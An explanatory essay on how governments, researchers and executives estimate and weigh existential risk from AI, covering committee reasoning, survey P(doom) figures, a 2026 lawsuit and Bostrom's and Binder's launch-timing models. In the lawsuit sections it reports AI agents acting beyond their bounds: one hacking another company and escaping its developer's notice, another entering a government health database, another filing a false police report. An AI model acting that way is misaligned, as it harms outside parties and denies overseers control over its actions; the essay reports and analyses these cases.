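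By the end of the discussion, the horizon had become a reason to rank one danger below another. Used this way, it discounts future deaths heavily, counting a death within three years in full and one in eleven years for almost nothing. Even at the highest official American discount rate, 7% a year, a death in eleven years would count nearly half as much as one today.

Waiting can be reasonable if the danger is ten years away, because officials will understand it better in five and money spent today may go on the wrong defences. But waiting is safe only if a warning comes early enough to act on. The committee had found that there were no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable growth in capabilities, which it called an "intelligence blind spot".

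Its practical advice was better than its reasoning about existential risk. It recommended that the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, publish as an immediate priority an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and their warning signs. It also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Both measures would help against both existential and smaller dangers.

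### What the borrowed paper calculated

The figure of 7 billion deaths comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who were then at the Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote that extinction would end the 7 billion lives of the current generation and also cause the loss of all future generations. The committee's use of the death toll is documented, but it left out the argument that the toll was part of.

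Nearly all of the estimated loss comes from future generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years if it avoided extinction, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. Seven billion deaths, with 50 years of life lost in each, come to 3.5 × 10¹¹ years, about 1/46,000 of that total.

Their paper is about engineered diseases, so the committee had no reason to borrow its probabilities for AI. Its method was more useful, because the two researchers faced the same difficulty of having no past cases to count. They divided the cost of a programme by the number of years of life it should save:

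cost per year of life = C ÷ (N × L × R)

Here C is $250 billion, the rough price of bringing the world's health systems up to international standards for a century. N is the expected number of extinction events in that century, L is the years of life lost in each (rounded to 10¹⁶), and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes, which they set at 1%. For N they tried three sources:

- **A survey:** participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave median estimates of 0.05% for extinction by a natural pandemic before 2100 and 2% for an engineered one.
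- **Laboratory risks:** they took a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic, and multiplied it by a 1-in-10,000 chance that such a pandemic proves existential. They called the second figure "somewhat arbitrary".
- **Past violence:** in biological and chemical terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. They extended this pattern, and a similar one for wars, to events with 5 billion deaths, and assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction.

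| Source of the probability | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per year of life, counting future generations | Cost per year of life at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory risks | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past violence | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

The highest probability is more than 10,000 times the lowest. If future generations count, the programme is cost-effective at every probability, because every cost in the third column is far below the $100,000 or so that rich countries will pay for a year of healthy life. Thorstad later recalculated the $18 to $50 estimate with a high background risk, so those costs may be much too low. At a 5% discount rate, the programme is cost-effective only on the survey's figures, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie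 said the survey answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

A government that sets aside the far future therefore has to be much more careful about the probability. The committee set aside the far future but described the probability in words instead of giving a number.

### The three years so far

The forecast period ends in early February 2027. The forecast has held in the plain sense that no AI disaster has come close to killing everyone. This is only weak support for the committee's ranking, because someone who had put the risk at 5% for those three years would also have expected them to pass safely.

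AI capabilities have changed faster than the death toll. Among catastrophic risks, the committee described AI agents that move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. It noted research suggesting that such systems did not yet exist, but added that a sudden leap was possible. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI found out only days later. It also cites press reports that one AI agent entered an Australian government healthcare database and another filed a false report with the Philadelphia police.

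These incidents are far smaller than anything the committee called catastrophic. They are still relevant to its argument, because a leading developer apparently learned of the escape after it happened, and the committee had described this kind of blind spot. They also show why planners have to keep moving their horizon forward. A ministry that set the problem aside in 2024 as "not within three years" would now need an answer for 2029 and would have done little to prepare one.

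### Fire insurance

Peers debated the committee's findings on 21 November 2024, as recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, attacked the committee's paragraphs on existential risk. He counted seven such paragraphs out of 259, and said that a promise about the next three years was no comfort to anyone hoping to live longer than that. He also objected to the committee's "hope" that concern would decline as understanding grew.

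His positive argument came from the astronomer Martin Rees, who had said it is worth paying "a substantial premium" to guard against a potentially devastating event, as people do when they insure a house against fire. The argument does not depend on counting people not yet born.

A government that accepts Strasburger's principle still needs a probability to decide how large the premium should be. Suppose a house is worth £300,000 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is £300, and a cautious owner might pay £400 for insurance. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is £3, and hardly anyone would pay £400.

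Insurance is an imperfect comparison for spending on AI safety, because insurance pays out after a loss and nobody would be alive to receive the money after extinction. The spending is more like buying a smoke alarm. Insurers may be unable to cover even smaller AI disasters. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes a November 2026 share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry can underwrite.

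The science minister, Lord Vallance, answered that experts hotly debate the threat. He contrasted Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who had called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", with Geoffrey Hinton, who had warned of the danger, and presented the view of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the balanced one. But disagreement among experts doesn't reduce the probability to zero. Suppose a minister is 90% confident that LeCun is right and the risk is zero, and 10% confident in an expert who puts the risk at 10%. The minister's own probability should then be 1%, the figure that Jones used as his baseline. Vallance did promise a response in proportion to that risk, with a central team to monitor AI risks and binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models.

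Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the inquiry, told the House of Lords that her committee had taken the risk seriously but had also noticed a power struggle within the technology industry. It did not want warnings about extinction to lead it to help a few companies concentrate their power. That is a good reason to discount claims about the danger from witnesses with a stake in the outcome, whether those claims are alarming or reassuring. The committee had recognised that both kinds can be self-interested when it wrote that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk.

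### A line that falls to zero

Wynne and Derr included human extinction in the Dallas Fed's chart of American income per head but gave it no probability. The red line shows a hypothetical future in which machines end scarcity, and the purple line shows one in which they end humanity. Wynne and Derr write that there is "little empirical evidence" for giving much weight to either. In their preferred scenario, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade, leaving Americans a few thousand dollars better off per head in 2050.

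The chart spread more widely than the article it came from. Moneywise ran a headline about a viral Dallas Fed chart with three possible AI futures. Someone who sees the three futures without probabilities could easily think the central bank considers extinction about as likely as the other two. Wynne and Derr had said nearly the opposite in their article, which carries a notice that the views are theirs and not the bank's.

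A scenario given "little weight" can still matter. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves income per head about 3% higher than it would have been. A 3% chance of extinction (the purple line) would cancel that gain in expected income per head, since 0.97 × 1.03 is almost exactly 1. This calculation leaves out the red line, which would raise the average. Anyone who thinks the preferred scenario is good news is therefore assuming that the chance of extinction is below about 3%, or that the red line makes up for it.

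GDP per head is a poor measure of this danger. It would rise if half the population died and output fell by less than half, and it would be undefined if everyone died. The chart is useful for comparing growth forecasts, but it is a poor guide to how much a society should spend to avoid the outcome shown by the purple line.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known probabilities come from AI Impacts, a small research group that asks machine-learning researchers to forecast their own field. In 2022 it wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. One question was about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that these would be "extremely bad" (the survey's example was human extinction), and 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

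Two other questions mentioned extinction directly and went to separate groups:

- **Any cause:** what is the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species? The median of 149 answers was 5%.
- **Loss of control:** what is the chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome? The median of 162 answers was 10%.

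These answers can't both be right. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The more specific question probably made the disaster easier to picture, and so made it seem more likely.

In spring 2023 the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we cannot control AI. The claim is based on the median answer to the loss-of-control question, and "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people. The claim also leaves out disempowerment, so it describes a narrower and worse event than the question did.

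AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 and received replies from 2,778 people, about 15% of those it invited. Many more people answered each extinction question this time, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is a fair summary only of the top of that range.

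The larger sample makes it hard to argue now that only a fringe of the field worries about extinction. It also shows clearly that the small sample did not cause the gap between the two medians, and surveying more people won't remove it. Publishing papers on machine learning also doesn't prove that someone can forecast what societies will do with it.

### One sentence and its readers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it. The statement includes no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it in good faith.

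That September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the sentence in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. She proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and announced that AI start-ups would be able to train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. The speech is a documented use of the statement, but it included policies both to study the danger and to speed up the technology. The statement is compatible with both because it gives no probability for the danger and doesn't say how much should be given up to reduce it.

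The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also cited the statement as its source for comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then looked up how many people those could kill. The signatories had made a claim about priorities, which depend on likelihood and on what can be done as well as on deaths. The committee took only the death tolls from the comparison and reached the opposite conclusion about priority.

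### P(doom) in front of senators

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Executives have usually given theirs in interviews and on stage, but have tended to offer warnings without percentages in Congress.

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Senator Richard Blumenthal read the line back to him at a hearing in May 2023, then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and Altman replied about jobs. The hearing did not establish how likely Altman had thought the threat was or whether he still held that view.

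At the July 2023 hearing where Russell gave his $14 quadrillion estimate, Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out a large biological attack. He gave his best-known percentage, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", at a public event in September 2025. Swenson reports the rest of the remark, a 75% chance that they go well. Amodei named no date and did not define the bad outcome, which could include anything from extinction to a lasting dictatorship.

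### Whether a poor estimate is better than none

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on any of these figures. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can work out an asteroid's path from physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory to calculate from. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to defer to it.

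Hiring people with a good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary questions barely test skill with rare events. A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred disasters that really have a 0.01% chance exaggerates each risk a hundredfold, but the total penalty is only 0.01 if none of them happens. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to the eventual winner of an election gets a penalty of 0.16 on that question alone.

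In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary questions, and had them argue for months. The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 stayed far apart. These estimates and the other figures are all called P(doom), but they refer to many different events.

| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
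|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, median | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts respondents, median | Extinction or severe disempowerment, any AI cause | No date | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents, median | The same, from loss of control | No date | 10% |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | Within a century | 10% |
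| Dario Amodei | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that when a democratic state restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's private hunch is not such a reason.

Defenders of the numbers reply that a government can't avoid having a probability, because its decisions imply one. A finance ministry that rejects the $10 billion programme in the earlier example because of its cost is acting as if the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade were below the break-even point of 1 in 6,500. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to roughly 1 in 2,000 per decade. Even the most sceptical group in the table would therefore support the programme, but only narrowly, because the answer would change if its estimate were about three times too high.

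Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the related point that doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the expected risk. Suppose an official's best guess is one in a million, but she sees a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. The average is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times her best guess. An official who ignores the subject because the estimates are unreliable is treating doubt as a reason to worry less.

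Both replies are correct but limited. A decision shows only which side of a threshold the decider is on, which doesn't help someone who is still deciding. People can also average in a little doubt about any imaginable disaster, so that method leads back towards fanaticism. And the official should be equally unsure whether the proposed policy would reduce the danger or increase it.

How much the disputed probabilities matter depends on how much a policy would sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept measures that would be helpful across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Reporting rules and safety tests can meet that standard, so their supporters and the critics of P(doom) disagree less than they seem to. Halting the development of advanced AI would give up very large benefits, so whether it is worthwhile may well depend on whether the risk is 0.4%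 or 25%. The estimates are least useful for this kind of decision.

### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, asked a court in San Francisco to order such a halt. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's law against unfair business practices. Their case relies heavily on what company leaders have said. They quote Altman's blog post, Amodei's 25% and Elon Musk on "civilization destruction", and also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs say of these warnings that "Defendants are not wrong."

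The plaintiffs claim more than their quotations support. They write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. Among the leaders' remarks quoted in their introduction, only Amodei's includes a figure, 25%, and he was not speaking specifically of extinction. A 25% chance that everyone dies would mean 2 billion expected deaths. Mass unemployment or political repression at the same odds would be terrible in a different way and would call for different remedies.

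The plaintiffs then say that the threat Amodei described includes a large biological attack, but their source is a news report on his July 2023 Senate testimony, more than two years before the article they cite for the percentage. They combine that warning, which included no probability, with a percentage whose meaning was not defined. They also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds at least half like a joke, and he made it before OpenAI had built anything.

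Unreliable probabilities may still be of some use to a court. If the question is whether a company knew its product was dangerous, a sincere warning from its chief executive is relevant even if the percentage is a guess. A judge deciding whether to stop the work needs to know more, including how likely the harm is and whether an order against these companies would reduce it. Share-offering documents are weaker evidence of how likely the harm is than they look, because companies have good legal reasons to tell investors about every danger they can think of.

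The plaintiffs also have grounds that do not depend on P(doom). They argue that the companies have created a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work, according to Swenson. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs want the court to treat as unlawful. Two of these, releasing systems that hack other people's computers and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control, have reportedly happened already. The others are building AI that improves itself, building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks. For those three, the court would have to consider future risks that nobody can measure.

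Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful about suing to prevent a disaster. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November. Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida has asked a judge to forbid the company from developing new models without outside oversight. After that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

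The lawsuit also makes it riskier for an executive to answer the question honestly. A chief executive who says 25% can now expect plaintiffs to quote the figure in a complaint. If company lawyers advise executives to stop giving estimates, legislators will hear fewer numbers from the people who know most about the systems.

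## When to launch: models of delay and what became of them

A court that ordered AI companies to stop would also have to say when they could start again. Timing models address that question by comparing what is lost by waiting to launch a risky technology with the safety gained. They give a recommended date or level of risk at which to go ahead.

Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the simplest version of his 2026 model, the same cut is worth a delay of about five months. Most of the difference comes from whose lives he counts.

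### Ten million years

The 2003 result follows from simple arithmetic. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use their energy at a steady rate for one billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose it 1% of the total. Raising its chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would gain the same amount in expectation, which would offset the delay. If the civilisation could use the energy for longer, the same increase would justify a longer delay.

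The calculation counts people who may never exist, and it doesn't discount their welfare for coming later. A discount rate of 1% a year would reduce the worthwhile delay to about one year. The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If humanity ran a 0.1% risk of extinction in each year of delay, about ten years of waiting would cancel the whole gain.

Bostrom saw even then that a person-affecting view could give a different answer. Medicine might advance fast enough for some people already alive to enjoy the distant future, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. Someone who counted only existing people would then have a reason to hurry, because those people might die of old age first, and would have to weigh that risk against the risk of a catastrophe. He didn't do that calculation until 2026.

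### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves greatly. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring about that improvement.

His first model offers only two options, launching now or never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. That gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

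- (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40
- *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 97%, a person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average, which just beats 40. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. In the basic case *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and the qualities are equal.

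The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on how much medicine that doesn't exist could extend life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections, but that is fair only if it can stop ageing.

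### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the option most people would prefer, which is to wait until the technology is safer. The second model adds it. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it by a fixed proportion *g* each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

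where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The expression in brackets comes to 2.68, its logarithm is 0.99, and the best wait is 9.4 years. Launching at once gives the average person 700 more years in expectation. Waiting 9.4 years raises that to about 910, even though a fifth of the population dies during the wait. Waiting 20 years gives about 813.

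In the model, one person in forty dies each year, so a year's delay gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. When the risk of catastrophe is already low, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least 2.4 percentage points. At that rate, a one-point reduction justifies about five months of delay. When the risk is 50%, a reduction of 1.2 points is enough to justify the year, because people have less reason to hurry towards a launch that has an even chance of killing them.

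Some of the waiting times that Bostrom gives are:

| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify one.

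A modest delay can still end in a very dangerous launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start. Launching at that risk means 1.5 billion expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. In the 50% example, the risk takes nine years to fall that far, so a recommendation to wait nine years is also a recommendation to launch at 19% risk, though it sounds much more cautious.

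### Discounting and better lives

The basic model gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as one next year. With a 3% discount rate, an average of 1,400 more years counts as only about 33, and an average of 40 counts as 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. At 7%, the higher of the two rates in the White House's 2003 guidance, it would be about 26%. The comparison with official practice is loose, because Bostrom's rate measures only how much less people care about later years.

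The next table adds his assumptions one at a time. The last column also allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer.

| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life twice as good | The same, with extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50% risk, 1% progress | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
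| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% risk, 10% progress | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

In the second row, the recommended launch date moves from today to 29 years away and back to today, with no new information about AI. This is a reason to doubt any date taken from the model. The other rows vary much less, and Bostrom bases his claim that delays are usually modest on cases like them.

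A better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress on safety, waiting is best whenever the risk exceeds about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. Waiting improves the odds of reaching that life, and those odds matter more the better it would be. Discounting favours delay if a launch only lengthens life, but it can favour an earlier launch if life would also become far better, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon.

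The model makes only a small allowance for caution. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Under the setting he takes from health economics, and ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left would refuse that toss but accept one that offered 102 years instead of 80. Many people would refuse that too, and they would want a longer wait than the last column gives.

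### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the simple timing model, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He therefore divides the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away. Safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months afterward, by 25% over the following year, and much more slowly after that. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk and nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once it does. The launch then comes in 5.8 years, at a risk of about 9.4%.

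If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years. That brings the launch forward by four and a half years and raises the risk to about 10.5%. The extra percentage point adds 80 million expected deaths, but ordinary causes would kill about 280 million people in four and a half years, so someone who counts only existing people should accept the trade. Under the 2003 calculation, avoiding that extra percentage point of risk would justify a delay of ten million years.

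Bostrom sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Slowing down at the end is useful only if it brings a burst of safety progress, which nobody has yet observed, and it requires someone to be able to stop. He thinks a pause is least troublesome when the leading developer gives up some of its lead, but notes that any lead is now only a few months. Moving quickly at first could leave no time to slow down later.

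He also models safety tests. Researchers begin without knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and they run a test every time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even such crude tests help, and they change the answer from a launch date to a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. This result is the closest of his to the decision rules that companies write.

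The paper ends far more cautiously than it begins. It lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, such as work moving to less scrupulous developers or a temporary halt becoming permanent. Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### The same formula with a different death rate

Binder's earlier and simpler model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), shows what drives the reversal. The aim is to maximise the probability that humanity survives and realises its potential. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, that a superintelligence could protect it from. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a successful launch equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If this yearly extinction risk is *λ*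 and AI risk declines at a steady rate *r*, humanity should launch once the AI risk has fallen to *λ*/(*λ* + *r*).

Bostrom's rule is almost identical to Binder's. His threshold is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), and *m*₁ is so small that it hardly matters. The main difference is that Binder uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction (0.1% in Binder's example) where Bostrom uses an individual's yearly risk of death (2.5% in Bostrom's model). If safety improves by 10% a year, the acceptable risk at launch is just under 1% with Binder's figure and about 19% with Bostrom's.

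| Starting risk | Wait if humanity's survival is what counts | Wait if existing people's years of life are what count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | Launch at once |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 38 years | 9.4 years |

Both columns use the same rate of safety progress, and neither discounts the future. About half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year wait. Binder's calculation gives those deaths no weight as long as humanity survives, while Bostrom's counts only people now alive.

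As a compromise between the two, a commenter on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, modified the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

But counting future generations doesn't always favour delay. Binder concludes that humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, because background risk is never zero. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it adds danger now, because richer societies can spend more on safety.

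Binder also found that safety research could increase the danger to everyone. A government that put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% would launch at a risk of nearly 9%, well before humanity as a whole should want it to. If a published technique lowered the risk from 15% to 8%, such a government might launch when it would otherwise have waited.

In Jones's 2024 model, the main benefit of AI is higher income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the model's planner would accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction for the growth that AI might bring. If the value of extra income falls faster than that, the planner would accept almost no risk. The acceptable risk rises steeply again if AI also lowers death rates, because a person who is already rich gains little from more money but still gains a great deal from more years of life. In both Jones's model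 and Bostrom's, then, large risks look worthwhile because AI could lengthen lives.

### What Clark's readers learned

Within weeks of the 2026 paper's release, Jack Clark summarized it in his newsletter, which has a large audience in the AI industry. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his summary is the best available evidence of how an AI company's leadership received a timing model. The table compares his summary with the paper's conditions.

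| Bostrom's paper | Clark's summary |
|---|---|
| Counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work | Mentions "all the humans alive today" but never states the restriction |
| Leaves out digital minds with moral status and other exotic matters | Omitted |
| Assumes that success brings an average of 1,400 more years | Says that superintelligence could "improve human health" |
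| Finds that launching now can beat never launching at risks of up to 97% | Speaks of a "non-zero chance" of killing the species |
| Makes the best delay depend on the starting risk and safety progress | Kept, with a long quotation |
| Tests discounting and aversion to risk, which lengthen many waits | Omitted |
| Lists 14 ways a pause could backfire | Gives four |
| Favours a brief pause at the end | Kept |
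| Supports no particular policy by itself | Headline: "so we should go for it" |

Clark's most important omission is that the model gave no weight to survival beyond the present population. Clark quotes Bostrom as saying that a successful transition would also safeguard the long-term survival of intelligent life, so a reader could easily conclude that the model included that survival and still favoured speed. Readers of the economics blog Marginal Revolution were less likely to be misled that month, because the blog reprinted Bostrom's abstract, which states the person-affecting stance in its second sentence.

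Clark also writes that the argument leads to the view that every wasted moment increases human suffering. In the model, that is true only after the best launch date has passed. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the first nine years of waiting add about 210 years to the average person's life expectancy.

Some of the overconfidence was in Bostrom's paper itself. Clark quotes a version in which it "becomes clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. The forum copy uses "plausible" instead, which suits a result with so many assumptions much better.

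Clark improved on his source in one respect by suggesting that critics might compare a last-minute pause to catching a falling knife, since pausing too early or too late does harm. The main timing models assume that the decision-maker knows the starting risk and the pace of safety research and then picks the best date exactly, but real developers could miss it by years.

The newsletter clearly uses the paper, which it names and quotes at length. But Clark was writing for his own readers, and his summary is not evidence that Anthropic has used the model to schedule anything.

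### Three arguments about pace

The investor Marc Andreessen made the moral case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Bostrom's timing model weighs such deaths against the risk of launching. If the starting risk is zero, the model recommends launching at once, because lives are lost with every day of delay. If the starting risk is 20% and safety improves by half each year, launching at once would lose more lives in expectation than waiting 2.6 years.

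Andreessen's manifesto appeared more than two years before the paper, so the paper can't have influenced it, and his argument counts as resemblance. Critics of drug regulation have complained for decades that slow approval kills patients, and he needed only that complaint to make his argument. He also leaves out the risk that makes drug regulation difficult, which is that untested treatments can kill people too.

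In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, Sam Altman distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how quickly more powerful systems follow. He thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. He expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and to leave less of an "overhang", a stock of computing hardware that developers could put to use all at once after a breakthrough. A slow takeoff would give people time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. He added that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

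This sounds much like "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which appeared three years later. But Altman recommended an early arrival because he thought it would reduce the risk, whereas Bostrom, in his model, accepts extra risk to save people from dying of other causes. Someone who cares mainly about future generations could therefore agree with Altman and reject Bostrom's argument. A weakness of the overhang argument is that it assumes hardware will accumulate whatever developers do. A company that pays for a rapid expansion of chip production is helping to create the overhang it cites as a reason to hurry.

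Altman had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but his document contains no death rates, life expectancies or calculation of when waiting stops being worthwhile. Its argument resembles that of a timing model, but the document doesn't show that he used one.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Bostrom cites the essay in support of his claims about curing disease and reversing ageing, so the medical hopes in the 2026 model come partly from the head of a company that sells AI. That is a reason to examine them more carefully, though not to dismiss them.

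Amodei's 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about danger. According to Häggström, it covers misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power, lost jobs and unforeseen risks, but Amodei still insists on pressing ahead with more capable systems. His main reason is that rivals would carry on if his company stopped. He does see room for a slight slowdown, in which democracies deny advanced chips to autocracies and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. This resembles the pause that Bostrom considers least troublesome, but Amodei bases it on geopolitics rather than a comparison of death rates.

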